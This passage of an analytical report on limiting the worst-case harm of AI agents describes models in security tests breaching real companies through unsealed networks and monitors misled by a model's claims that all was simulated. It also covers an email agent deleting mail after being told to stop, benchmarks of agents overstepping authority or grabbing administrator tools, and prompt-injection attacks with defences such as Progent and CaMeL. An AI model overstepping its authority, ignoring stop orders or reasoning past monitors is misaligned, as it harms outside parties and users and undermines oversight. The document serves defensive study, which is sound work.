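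The change came from experiments in which researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and edited the evidence they saw. When researchers made it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged more risk of real harm but continued much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It became much less likely to attack when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic now sees two faults, biased reasoning about the evidence and reckless persistence with the task.

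Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended, and this holds whether the models were deceived, reckless or both. Researchers needed weeks of experiments to revise their account of the cause, but capping the severity through isolation did not depend on which account was right.

A model that stops by itself is no substitute for a network limit. The internal research model ended its attack once it concluded that the target was real, which Anthropic at first took as a hopeful sign. But when researchers replayed the run, the model continued the attack in most of the replays, so the first result may have been luck. Google's Gemini also stopped in each of its three incidents. Google cited this as proof that its safety measures had worked and as its reason for not disclosing the incidents earlier, according to Financial Express'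 *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*. That seems generous, since the model was already inside three companies by the time it stopped.

### One supplier, four developers

| Developer | Disclosed or confirmed (2026) | Real systems that its models entered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July, 9 September | Three organisations, plus third parties in the fourth incident |
| OpenAI | 4 August | One website |
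| Meta | 5 August | One third-party service |
| Google | 18 September | Three companies |

Adding up the rows could overcount the victims, because some rows may describe the same one. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that several models from different customers targeted one real domain whose name matched a fictional company's. OpenAI (2026) describes a name clash of this kind. Meta's statement is vaguer, but Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, quote Irregular as calling Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed.

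Irregular attributes the whole matter to a single test scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that each of the three July incidents involved a different scenario. The incidents shared an open internet connection. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a similar objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He also complained that outsiders could not test any of Irregular's claims. Irregular gave no total count of incidents. It said it had no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems, but this did not cover the outside parties whose systems the models had entered.

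Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the events suggest a problem with a supplier, because they all came from one badly configured environment, whereas four developers independently losing control of four models would suggest something about the models' capability. Constantin is right about why the connection was open, but leaves out what Anthropic later found about how its models behaved once they were online.

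Suppose, for illustration, that any test environment has a 1% chance of an unnoticed open connection to the internet. If four developers use four independent environments, the chance that all four connections are open at once is one in 100 million. If they share one environment, it is one in 100. Each developer's own risk is still 1%, and the average number of exposed developers is the same, but all four are a million times more likely to lose the network limit together.

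This is Saltzer and Schroeder's least common mechanism applied to companies. But a shared specialist may be better at the job than four separate teams, which would lower the 1%. It can also spread a warning quickly. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. The public waited longer. On 7 August Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*), and Google's case came out six weeks later.

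Developers may find it hard to avoid sharing a test supplier. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, a Romanian report that draws on CNBC, describes Irregular as a company of about 35 employees and one of few suppliers of advanced security tests for AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they will keep working with it. A developer that stays with a shared supplier can still avoid the supplier's mistakes if it does its own check of the test environment.

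### What a network limit rules out

The strictest network limit is no connection at all. The machine where the agent runs commands has no route to anything outside the test, so the agent can't attack outsiders, publish anything or send data out, whatever it believes about its situation. The agent can still do harm inside the environment, which matters if someone has left real data or working keys there. It can also cause harm outside through anything people take from the test, such as a program that a researcher copies and runs elsewhere, or through a flaw in the isolation software.

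Even an isolated test environment often needs one network connection, because the model usually runs on its developer's servers and has to exchange messages with the machine under test. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 31 August 2026) sets a default for partners that test Anthropic's models with reduced safeguards, under which the environment may connect only to the model's API and the API keys are kept outside the environment.

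A list of permitted destinations is looser. The agent can reach the listed addresses and the network blocks everything else, which follows the principle of fail-safe defaults. This prevents direct contact with unlisted organisations, but a permitted site may still pass things on to them. If a site that offers software for download also accepts uploads, the agent's authority, in Miller and Shapiro's sense, extends to everyone who installs an upload, although the list names none of them. A read-only copy of the site inside the test environment would remove that route. An analyst therefore has to check what each destination will do on the agent's behalf, which is feasible if the list is short.

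A simulated internet consists of imitation websites and services that run inside the test environment. The model can search, log in and send messages, and if there is no route outside, this rules out the same harms to strangers as having no connection. But the imitation sites do not themselves block access to the real internet. Irregular's environment contained a simulated company, and its instructions gave the target's internal addresses, but the model could also reach the real internet from the same machines.

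An open connection that is assumed to be closed may well be worse than one that everyone knows about. A model has less reason to hold back if it thinks the real systems it reaches are simulated, and testers have less reason to watch a network they believe is closed. Anthropic's internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was on a full replica.

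### Checking that the limit is in force

Each of these limits is a claim about how particular machines and filters are configured at a particular time. The claim can become false if someone changes a setting, copies an old template or misreads a colleague's message, even though the system diagram stays the same.

Good behaviour is poor evidence that a test environment's network is restricted, because agents can produce thousands of clean transcripts even when the network is open. In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of seeing a breach. Irregular reports a rate of fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations and says the trouble usually began after hundreds of turns.

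A direct check needs far less evidence. Before a run starts, a small program in the agent's environment, with the agent's access, tries to contact an outside server that the testers control. If it succeeds, the run doesn't start. The testers should also run the program on a deliberately open machine to confirm that it can detect a working connection. The program has to try every type of connection the environment could support. It covers only the moment at which it runs, so the principle of complete mediation suggests repeating it before each run. Ideally, someone other than the person who configured the network runs the check. With a shared supplier, the developer whose model is under test could run it.

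Alarms cover the time between checks. Irregular compares monitoring these tests to searching for a needle in a "highly suspicious haystack", because the models are supposed to attack things and ordinary security tools flag the legitimate attacks too. This makes it hard to judge what an agent is doing, but it is much less of a problem for a rule about where traffic goes. A sealed environment should have no outside contact except calls to the model, so an alarm can go off at the first other contact without anyone having to interpret the exercise. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so an early alarm could have cut them short.

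Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic in a letter whether anyone had collected network logs from these environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. He wrote that an earlier reply had not answered the first version of the question. This is probably the most useful question in the letter, because such logs would record outside contact regardless of what the model wrote about it.

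The model's own reasoning can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after a run. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's arguments that everything was simulated. Separate monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught the behaviour.

Testers can also check whether information leaves the environment by filling it with fake keys that look real, open nothing, and send an alert if anyone tries them. An alert from an outside service would show that information had left. A lack of alerts is only weak evidence that none had, because an agent may never use the keys. If every key in the environment is fake, the agent also can't use any of them to gain further access.

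### What changed after July

Anthropic conceded in August that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It says the work it began in April to harden its internal security missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. After the incidents, it paused its partners' cyber tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own. It also moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation and added a classifier. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

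Partners now have to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. They also have the model look for weaknesses beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access. They confirm that the exercise has a solution, because agents that can't complete a task tend to look for a solution outside the environment. Prompts must state what is in scope and phrase the boundary as an instruction ("You should not access the internet"), not as a fact. The wording may lower P(F), but only the sealed network lowers C.

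Irregular is probably not the only organisation that needs checks. Anthropic examined recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its isolation software, but models had made use of various misconfigurations. None of these led to a compromise of outside systems. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that an initial scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That is reassuring about past harm, but it doesn't establish that METR's network limits were in force.

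METR is also investigating the four Anthropic incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and covers staff interviews and transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. In October, Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). Such access could let an outsider test companies' claims about configuration, which the public has so far had to take on trust.

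Irregular has promised to coordinate more closely with customers on each test's setup, repeatedly check fictional names against real domains, do more manual review and publish an open white paper on safe testing. The name checks would remove one source of confusion, but they would not block internet access. Irregular also says some tests need the real internet, because real attackers use it and a sealed test would understate what a model can do for them.

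Those tests cannot have a cap near zero. Anthropic says it will work with evaluators to find out whether they can reliably detect and halt a model that leaves its declared scope. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in the July test in which an agent pressed a software maintainer. According to OpenAI, monitoring of data transfers raised the alarm three days after that test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. A faster alarm would shorten such a breach but would set no upper limit on what an agent can do before someone responds.

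## A shop run by a model: what a fixed balance limits

Nobody could sensibly estimate how much harm a hacking agent might do on the open internet. Spending is easier to limit, because an account that holds $500 and has no overdraft cannot pay out $600. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Some of their mistakes lost only the shop's own money, but others were promises that could have cost more than the shop had.

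### The shop and its money

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. An instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and answered customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the shop and played the part of the wholesaler.

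Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on the messaging service Slack. It also had an email tool, which could not send real email, for ordering goods and asking for physical help. Andon Labs charged for this help by the hour.

The prompt gave Claudius a starting balance, which the published version leaves blank, and one financial rule: "You go bankrupt if your money balance goes below $0". Like the network limit in the hacking tests, this rule was only a line in a prompt. Claudius tracked its balance in its own notes, so its spending was really capped only if Andon Labs, which filled the orders, refused any that the shop couldn't pay for.

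The shop lost money. Claudius quoted prices for tungsten cubes and other metal novelties without checking what they cost, and the shop's net value fell most steeply when it bought a lot of cubes to sell for less than it had paid. Employees talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube. It also passed up easy profits, as when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15 and Claudius said it would keep the request in mind.

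The second phase went better, according to Anthropic's follow-up post, *Project Vend* (December 2025). Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, could always see what it had paid for each item, and had opened branches in New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Claudius could browse suppliers' websites but still had no payment interface, so a person checked every purchase.

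Claudius also got a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. The manager's arithmetic was also unreliable. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and gave the gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. The error is harmless, but it is a good reason to have ordinary software keep the accounts.

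### Why a prepaid balance is a clear cap

A prepaid balance is money the owner has already set aside. When the account is empty, the next payment fails, whatever the reason for the spending.

All three conditions for a severity cap are also unusually easy to check when the harm comes from direct spending. The payment provider enforces the limit. The agent can't reach money outside the account, as long as there is no overdraft and no automatic top-up from the owner's card. The limit and the loss are both in dollars, so valuing the harm takes almost no judgement.

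A shop complicates this a little, because it takes money in as well as paying it out. If an owner puts in $1,000 and the shop then takes $4,000 from customers and keeps it in the account, the agent can lose $5,000. The owner can keep the cap down by regularly moving the takings to an account that the agent can't use. The agent can also lose stock, so the most it can lose at any moment is the cash plus the goods it controls. If it spends $700 of the original $1,000 on cubes and gives them all away, the balance is $300, the same as if it had placed a large order and kept the goods.

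Some of the cash may also, in effect, belong to customers. In the second phase, Claudius could create payment links and collect money before ordering an item, which protected the shop from customers who never paid but moved some of the risk to those who did. If 20 customers pay $50 each in advance and the agent spends the $1,000 on something else, the account is empty and the shop still owes them their goods or a refund.

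### What escapes the balance

The unfilled orders are one example of a debt that an agent can create without making a payment. There are several other ways for the total harm to exceed the balance:

- Credit: a supplier delivers now and bills the shop later.
- Refunds and store credits: the agent promises money or goods that the shop must find after the cash has gone.
- Chargebacks: a customer's bank reverses a card payment after the goods have left the shop.
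- Contracts: the agent agrees to pay an amount that depends on later events.
- Legal liability: the agent gives wrong information and the owner has to compensate someone who relied on it.
- Other people's losses: the agent causes harm that never reaches the owner's accounts.

Project Vend produced a good example of the contract problem when an engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large amount of onions in January. Seymour Cash liked the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, which it described as a "$260 baseline". The customer would buy the onions directly. If the January price was lower than the agreed price, the customer would pay the shop the difference, and if it was higher, the shop would pay the customer.

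The shop could have lost more than the $260. At $1.95 a pound, three times the agreed price, it would owe 400 × $1.30, or $520, and the amount would keep rising with the price. The most it could gain was $260, if onions became free. Signing the contract would not have changed the balance that day. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 American law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan.

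The job offer was similar. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius asked them to act as its security officer and began to negotiate a wage of $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the offer was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius backed down and said the CEO would have to approve it anyway. In both cases the agents were stopped by a bystander who happened to know the rules, not by a spending limit.

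In the first phase, customers paid through the payment service Venmo, and for a time Claudius told them to send the money to an account it had made up. A customer who paid a stranger's account as a result would have lost the money without any change to the shop's balance. Anthropic does not report that anyone lost money this way.

Whether an agent's promise binds its owner depends on the law and on what the owner has told other people. Sometimes the owner makes the promise binding on purpose. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees, and the company promised to carry out the exchanges the agents agreed on. Each employee had a $100 budget and afterwards received it as a gift card, plus the value of what they had sold and minus the value of what they had bought. Even a strictly enforced budget would limit only what an agent paid for other people's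 things, so the agent could still sell its owner's bicycle for $5.

An owner can also put the shop in a limited company, which generally limits the owner's loss to what the company holds. Unpaid suppliers and customers then bear the rest, so the total harm is no smaller.

### A chatbot that created a debt

Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada shows how little access an assistant needs to cost its owner money. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that travellers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days after the ticket was issued, even after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

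In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning it failed to take reasonable care to keep its statements to a customer accurate, and the customer reasonably relied on them and lost money. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, for a total of C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the claim "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

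The chatbot's answer linked to a page on that website with the correct policy, but the tribunal still ruled against Air Canada. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. So an owner may not be able to limit an agent's promises with a notice elsewhere on the site.

The chatbot could not make a payment or, as far as the decision shows, change a booking. But it could lead a customer to act on what it wrote, and the airline was legally liable for the customer's loss. An analyst who listed only the chatbot's permissions would have missed this and wrongly put its cap at zero.

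The case has limits as a precedent. Lerners LLP's *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* notes that the tribunal hears small claims of up to C$5,000. That cap limits what one customer can win there, but not an owner's liability in general. Air Canada also argued its case poorly. It relied on contract terms without supplying a copy, and it did not say what kind of chatbot it used, which may have been much simpler than a modern language model. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the ruling an incremental development, since earlier law had focused on liability for automated tools programmed in advance.

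The ruling also concerned carelessly given information, so it does not settle whether an agent can sign a contract for its owner. Because the standard was reasonable care, a company that had tested its chatbot properly might have won. Such care makes a company less likely to have to pay, but doesn't limit how much it might owe. Owners can do more by controlling what the agent may commit them to. A shop could let its agent look up refund rules only as fixed text written by staff, and have a separate program issue binding offers up to a set amount. The agent could still write something misleading in a free-form chat.

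### How payment mandates set limits

A prepaid balance suits an agent that has its own account. Many people will instead want an agent to buy things with their existing cards, and they need a way to authorize one purchase without giving the agent full use of the card. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this purpose in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for login standards.

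AP2 uses mandates, digitally signed records that nobody can alter without invalidating the signature. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay and from which card or account. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate before releasing a payment token, and the card network may check it too. Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates* describes the checkout mandate as protection for the business and the payment mandate as protection for the funds.

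AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, describes two ways to sign the mandates. If the user is present, the merchant signs the finished basket with its price. The user then sees that exact purchase on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code rather than a language model, and approves it. The user's signature then goes on both mandates.

A user who will be away signs "open" mandates in advance. These set limits instead of specifying an exact purchase, and they name a cryptographic key that belongs to the agent. When the agent later finds something to buy, it gets the merchant's signed basket and uses its key to sign "closed" mandates for that basket. The merchant and the wallet receive both sets of mandates and check that the purchase falls within the limits. In a simpler variant, the merchant and the wallet trust the company that provides the agent to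 obtain the user's consent and then sign for the user.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the limits that an open mandate can contain. For a payment, the user can fix:

- the smallest and largest amount of one purchase
- which merchants may receive the money
- which cards or accounts may pay
- the earliest and latest payment date
- how often the agent may reuse the mandate, and how many times
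- the total budget across repeated purchases

The checkout mandate can separately restrict merchants, items and quantities. Either mandate can have an expiry time, and the specification recommends the shortest one that still lets the agent finish. In the documentation's example, the agent may buy a particular pair of sneakers from one merchant for at most $200, and the authorization lasts an hour.

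If a merchant or wallet does not recognise a limit, it must treat the check as failed, following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. It can then ask for the user to come back and approve the exact purchase. A merchant that is unsure whether it can supply what the user wanted can do the same.

The design assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. An injected instruction may still make the agent choose a bad product, but AP2 claims that checking the limits keeps the worst financial effects "strictly bounded". This is a severity cap in the sense used here, and the claim seems right for a single checked purchase.

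But the cap is only as tight as the limits the user signs, and most of those limits are optional. The agent drafts the mandate that the user sees. An agent under an attacker's influence could propose a limit of $2,000 for a $200 pair of shoes, and the only defence would be the user reading the screen. The documentation could also lead programmers to make a mistake. It defines the maximum for one purchase as a whole number of cents, so the sample writes $200 as 20000, but another example writes the maximum as 100.50. A program that confused dollars with cents would set a limit 100 times too high or too low.

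Enforcement also has a gap, because an agent could sign several purchases under one single-use mandate before anyone has processed the first. AP2 forbids this but makes the agent's side responsible for preventing it. Wallets, card networks and payment processors may reject the duplicates, but the protocol does not require them to. If they don't, a mandate for one $200 pair of shoes could pay for five pairs, or $1,000. The documentation suggests having ordinary code check each mandate before it is signed with the agent's key. This check is an outside limit only if the model cannot get the key by another route, the way the PocketOS agent got the domain token.

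AP2 also leaves disputes for others to handle. The signed mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what each party approved, but they do not determine who must bear a loss.

### A $200 limit, with and without a total

Suppose a shop lets an agent buy supplies with a credit card that has $10,000 of unused credit. The owner signs a reusable mandate that allows at most $200 per purchase, and the merchants and the wallet enforce it correctly.

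| Limits in the mandate | Worst case | Most the agent can spend |
|---|---|---|
| $200 per purchase | 50 purchases of $200 | $10,000 |
| $200 per purchase, at most 12 purchases | 12 purchases of $200 | $2,400 |
| $200 per purchase, $500 in total | Two purchases of $200 and one of $100 | $500 |

The limit per purchase does not cap the total at all. In the first row, the card's remaining credit sets the cap, and the owner may not have thought of that figure as a limit on the agent. If L is the limit per purchase, N the number of purchases allowed, B the total budget and M the money available, then

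most the agent can spend = the smallest of N × L, B and M

A limit that the owner doesn't set is left out of the comparison. Only N or B can bring the cap below M, but the $200 limit is still useful because it stops a single absurdly large purchase and gives somebody a chance to notice a series of smaller ones.

A prepaid card with $500 on it would give the same cap as the third row, and it is easier to enforce. With a budget, the checking party has to keep a running total and add every purchase to it. If the mandate permits cards from two different wallets, each wallet would presumably see only its own payments, and someone would have to combine the totals. A budget also applies to one mandate at a time. If the owner forgets about the first mandate and signs a second one just like it, the agent can spend $1,000. The prepaid card would still run out at $500, however many mandates drew on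 it. (Ten copies of the agent with a card each would make ten caps to add up.)

Neither the budget nor the card limits what the agent agrees to pay later. With $500, it could put down ten deposits of $50 on orders worth $500 each. Every payment would be within the limits, and the suppliers might then require the shop to pay the remaining $4,500.

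## Limits on tool calls: what happens when they are enforced and when they are only requested

A payment mandate limits one kind of tool call, and a merchant and a wallet check it. An agent's other tools, such as email, files and databases, often have no such check. Their owners may instead write an instruction in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), which quotes her posts, the same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the instruction seems to have dropped out of the model's working memory. The agent started deleting emails and carried on after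 she told it to stop, so she had to run to her computer. If the agent's login had let it read mail but not delete it, losing the instruction would have done no damage.

### Agents that go beyond the request

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents overstep when only the user's instruction limits them. They built 286 test tasks from 44 real cases, in areas such as office work, shopping and healthcare. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then reports the correct fix. The researchers deliberately left the unauthorized action possible, but the agent can always finish the task without it.

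The researchers ran four models at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that runs a model in a loop and connects it to tools). In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent did something outside its authority. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best setup to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst.

Agents took an unauthorized action in 19.1% of the tasks they completed, so competence did not prevent overstepping. More reasoning made almost no difference, with a rate of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under pressure from ordinary circumstances, such as another person's message or an error during the task (23.5% of runs), than under pressure from a prompt injection (17.6%). A filter that looks for prompt injections would miss the ordinary cases.

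Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they asked the user something before finishing, compared with 21.6% when they didn't. This is only a correlation, and the simulated user was more reliable than real users are, since it always answered at once and never approved a forbidden action.

The tasks behind the 19.2% figure come from situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so it is not an estimate for everyday use. It may also be too low for these tasks, since Zhang and colleagues counted only the unauthorized actions they had listed beforehand. The exact rate matters little for a severity cap, because agents overstepped in about one run in ten even in the best setup. An analyst therefore still has to count the actions that the prompt forbids among those the agent might take.

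### Agents that pick the stronger tool

Owners also give agents powerful tools that a job may never need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents avoid such tools. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios offers six tools, any of which can do the job. Three have narrow permissions, and three have broader ones, such as administrator access or the power to skip a safety check.

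In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent tries an ordinary enrolment tool and gets a temporary error. It then switches to an administrator tool that bypasses the usual checks, although it could have retried the first tool or used one of the other two ordinary tools.

The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a stronger tool when it had not yet tried a weaker one. Six of the eleven models made over-privileged choices in more than 30% of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, did so in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

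Errors caused many of these choices. Every weaker tool failed on its first call and worked on the next. GPT-5.2 started with a stronger tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after one weaker tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. This is a strict standard, because a person might well do the same after two tools failed. But the situation is realistic, since the PocketOS agent also looked for a more powerful credential after it hit an obstacle.

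Yang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Prompts.** They told the agents to prefer the least powerful tool, avoid elevated permissions and retry before escalating. Agents chose stronger tools less often, but the effect weakened after a weaker tool had failed, which is when agents most needed the advice.
- **General safety training.** They tested models trained to refuse harmful requests. For Qwen2.5-7B, this training cut the harm score on another test from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.
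- **Training on tool choice.** They showed models good examples and then rewarded them for finishing with weaker tools. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little loss on general tests. The best result for any model was 18.9%.

The targeted training does not reduce the worst harm the agent could do, because the administrator tool is still available. The same is true of using a better model at PocketOS. In these scenarios, an owner could remove the stronger tools, because the weaker ones are always enough. In real jobs they are not always enough, so several research groups have built software that decides what an agent may do at each tool call.

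### One call under Progent

Progent is a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a list of rules. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The task on the list is to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account. One of the recent emails contains a prompt injection that tells the agent to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. An unprotected agent may forward the inbox and still post the summary, so the user may notice nothing.

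With Progent in place, the run goes like this:

1. A language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes the first rules. They allow only a search for that one email.
2. The agent finds the to-do list, which shows that the job needs more tools. The model proposes rules that also allow the agent to read the 20 most recent emails, look up the user's Slack name and post on Slack. These rules permit calls that the old ones blocked, so they need approval.
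3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the Slack rule to that one recipient. This only removes permissions, so Progent applies it automatically.
4. The agent reads the injection and tries to email the inbox to the attacker. Progent looks for rules about the email tool, finds none, and blocks the call.
5. Progent sends the agent an error message that gives the reason and repeats the original task. The agent then posts the summary, which the Slack rule permits.

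If any rules had covered the email tool, Progent would have compared the message's recipient and text with the rules' conditions. It checks rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one. It blocks any call that no rule mentions, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

Ordinary software, not a language model, makes the decision at step 4. It also decides whether new rules are wider than the old ones, using an SMT solver, a program that can prove whether any call exists that the new rules would permit and the old ones would block. The injection might fool the model that writes the rules into proposing one that allows email to the attacker, but the proposal would count as a widening, and the approver could refuse it.

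### A plan fixed in advance

CaMeL, a 2025 design, restricts the agent before it reads anything an attacker could have written. According to Shi and colleagues, it derives the order of the steps and the flow of data from the user's trusted request, so untrusted data cannot change what the program does.

Suppose the user asks directly for a summary of their 20 latest emails, to be posted to them on Slack. One model is given this request but none of the emails, and it writes a short program that reads the emails, gets a summary and posts it. Ordinary software runs the program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary. An injection in the emails may spoil the summary, but it can't get the inbox forwarded, because the program has no step that sends an email.

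This works only if the user's request determines the steps. CaMeL could not plan the to-do list job in advance, because the steps are in the email.

A fixed plan also does not stop an attack that needs only the steps already in the plan. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the plan includes a payment, and the attacker only has to change the account number. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) examines 144 combinations of a task and an attack, and finds 47 in which the planned steps could be enough for the attack to succeed. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each piece of data came from and applies policies to it. For example, a policy might block a payment if the account number came from an untrusted file.

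### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers often compare these defences on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated jobs for testing prompt injection. It has 97 user tasks, such as booking a hotel or paying a bill, set in an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. Each security test combines a user task with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The agent encounters the attacker's instructions in an email, file or web page that it reads during the task.

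Ordinary code then checks the result, because an injection could also fool a language model acting as judge. The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Researchers also report the share of user tasks that the agent completes, with and without an attack. The first version had 629 security tests, and *AgentCap* (2026) uses a later version with 949.

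| Defence | Agent's model | Attack success without and with the defence | Tasks completed under attack without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9%, 1.0% | About the same |
| CaMeL | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.8%, 0.2% | 61.5%, 37.0% |

The Progent figures come from the current version of Shi and colleagues' paper. They obtained the 1.0% in a setting that automatically approved every widening of the rules, to represent a careless user. When the first set of rules stayed unchanged, attacks succeeded in 2.5% of tests. When a person reviewed the first rules and every widening, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the rule changes were widenings, so the reviewer had fairly little to do.

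The CaMeL figures are averages over the four settings and come from an independent test in *ATrust* (2026). Nearly half of the drop in completed tasks was in travel, where the share completed under attack fell from 50.7% to 5.0%.

The two rows can't be compared fairly because they use different models, and because Shi and colleagues left out two travel attacks that try to make the agent prefer another real hotel. They argue that Progent is not meant to stop such attacks, and that an attacker who controls the hotel information could simply falsify it.

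Newer models also resist these attacks better without any defence. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports that no attacks succeeded against two current models, each tested on 20 banking cases without a defence. The sample is small, and zero successes in 20 independent tests would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The models also attempted some of the payments the attacker wanted. The outside check, when in place, blocked seven such calls.

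### Hiding risky tools until a step needs them

Progent blocks a bad call after the agent has attempted it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes software that controls which tools the agent can see and use at each step. Someone records what each tool needs, what it produces and how risky it is. The software then searches for a route from the current state to the user's goal, prefers routes with less risk, and shows the agent only the tools for the next step. Each risky tool also has a condition, such as a confirmed recipient for sending email, and stays hidden until a trusted source, such as the user, has met it.

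An agent that has to summarise an email never sees the tool for sending one, and an agent that has to reply sees it only after the recipient has been confirmed.

Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 simulated tasks with 100 tools, using a scripted agent that obeyed every injection if it could see the necessary tool. With all the tools visible, every attack succeeded. When the software showed only the tools for the next step but ignored risk, 25% succeeded. With the risk conditions added, none did, and the agent still completed every task. When seven language models replaced the scripted agent, 25% of attacks again succeeded without the risk conditions and none with them. The models used about 17% more tokens with the risk conditions.

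The zero is almost true by definition, because an agent cannot use a tool that the software refuses to run. It is harder to ensure that a condition counts as met only when it really is. Iyer and Babu show that the defence fails if an injection can meet a condition itself, for example by marking the attacker's address as confirmed. Their own tool list also looks lenient in places. It treats reading an email as establishing approval to delete it, which would not have helped Yue.

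Hiding tools lowers the severity cap for only some jobs, because the cap has to cover every tool that could appear during a run. In the summary job, the tools for sending and deleting never appear, so the cap falls. In the reply job, the sending tool appears, and Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their method does not stop the agent from using it with bad arguments. The agent could send the wrong text, or write to the wrong person if nothing ties the tool to the confirmed recipient. This job also needs limits on tool arguments, such as Progent's.

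### Why a low attack rate is not a severity cap

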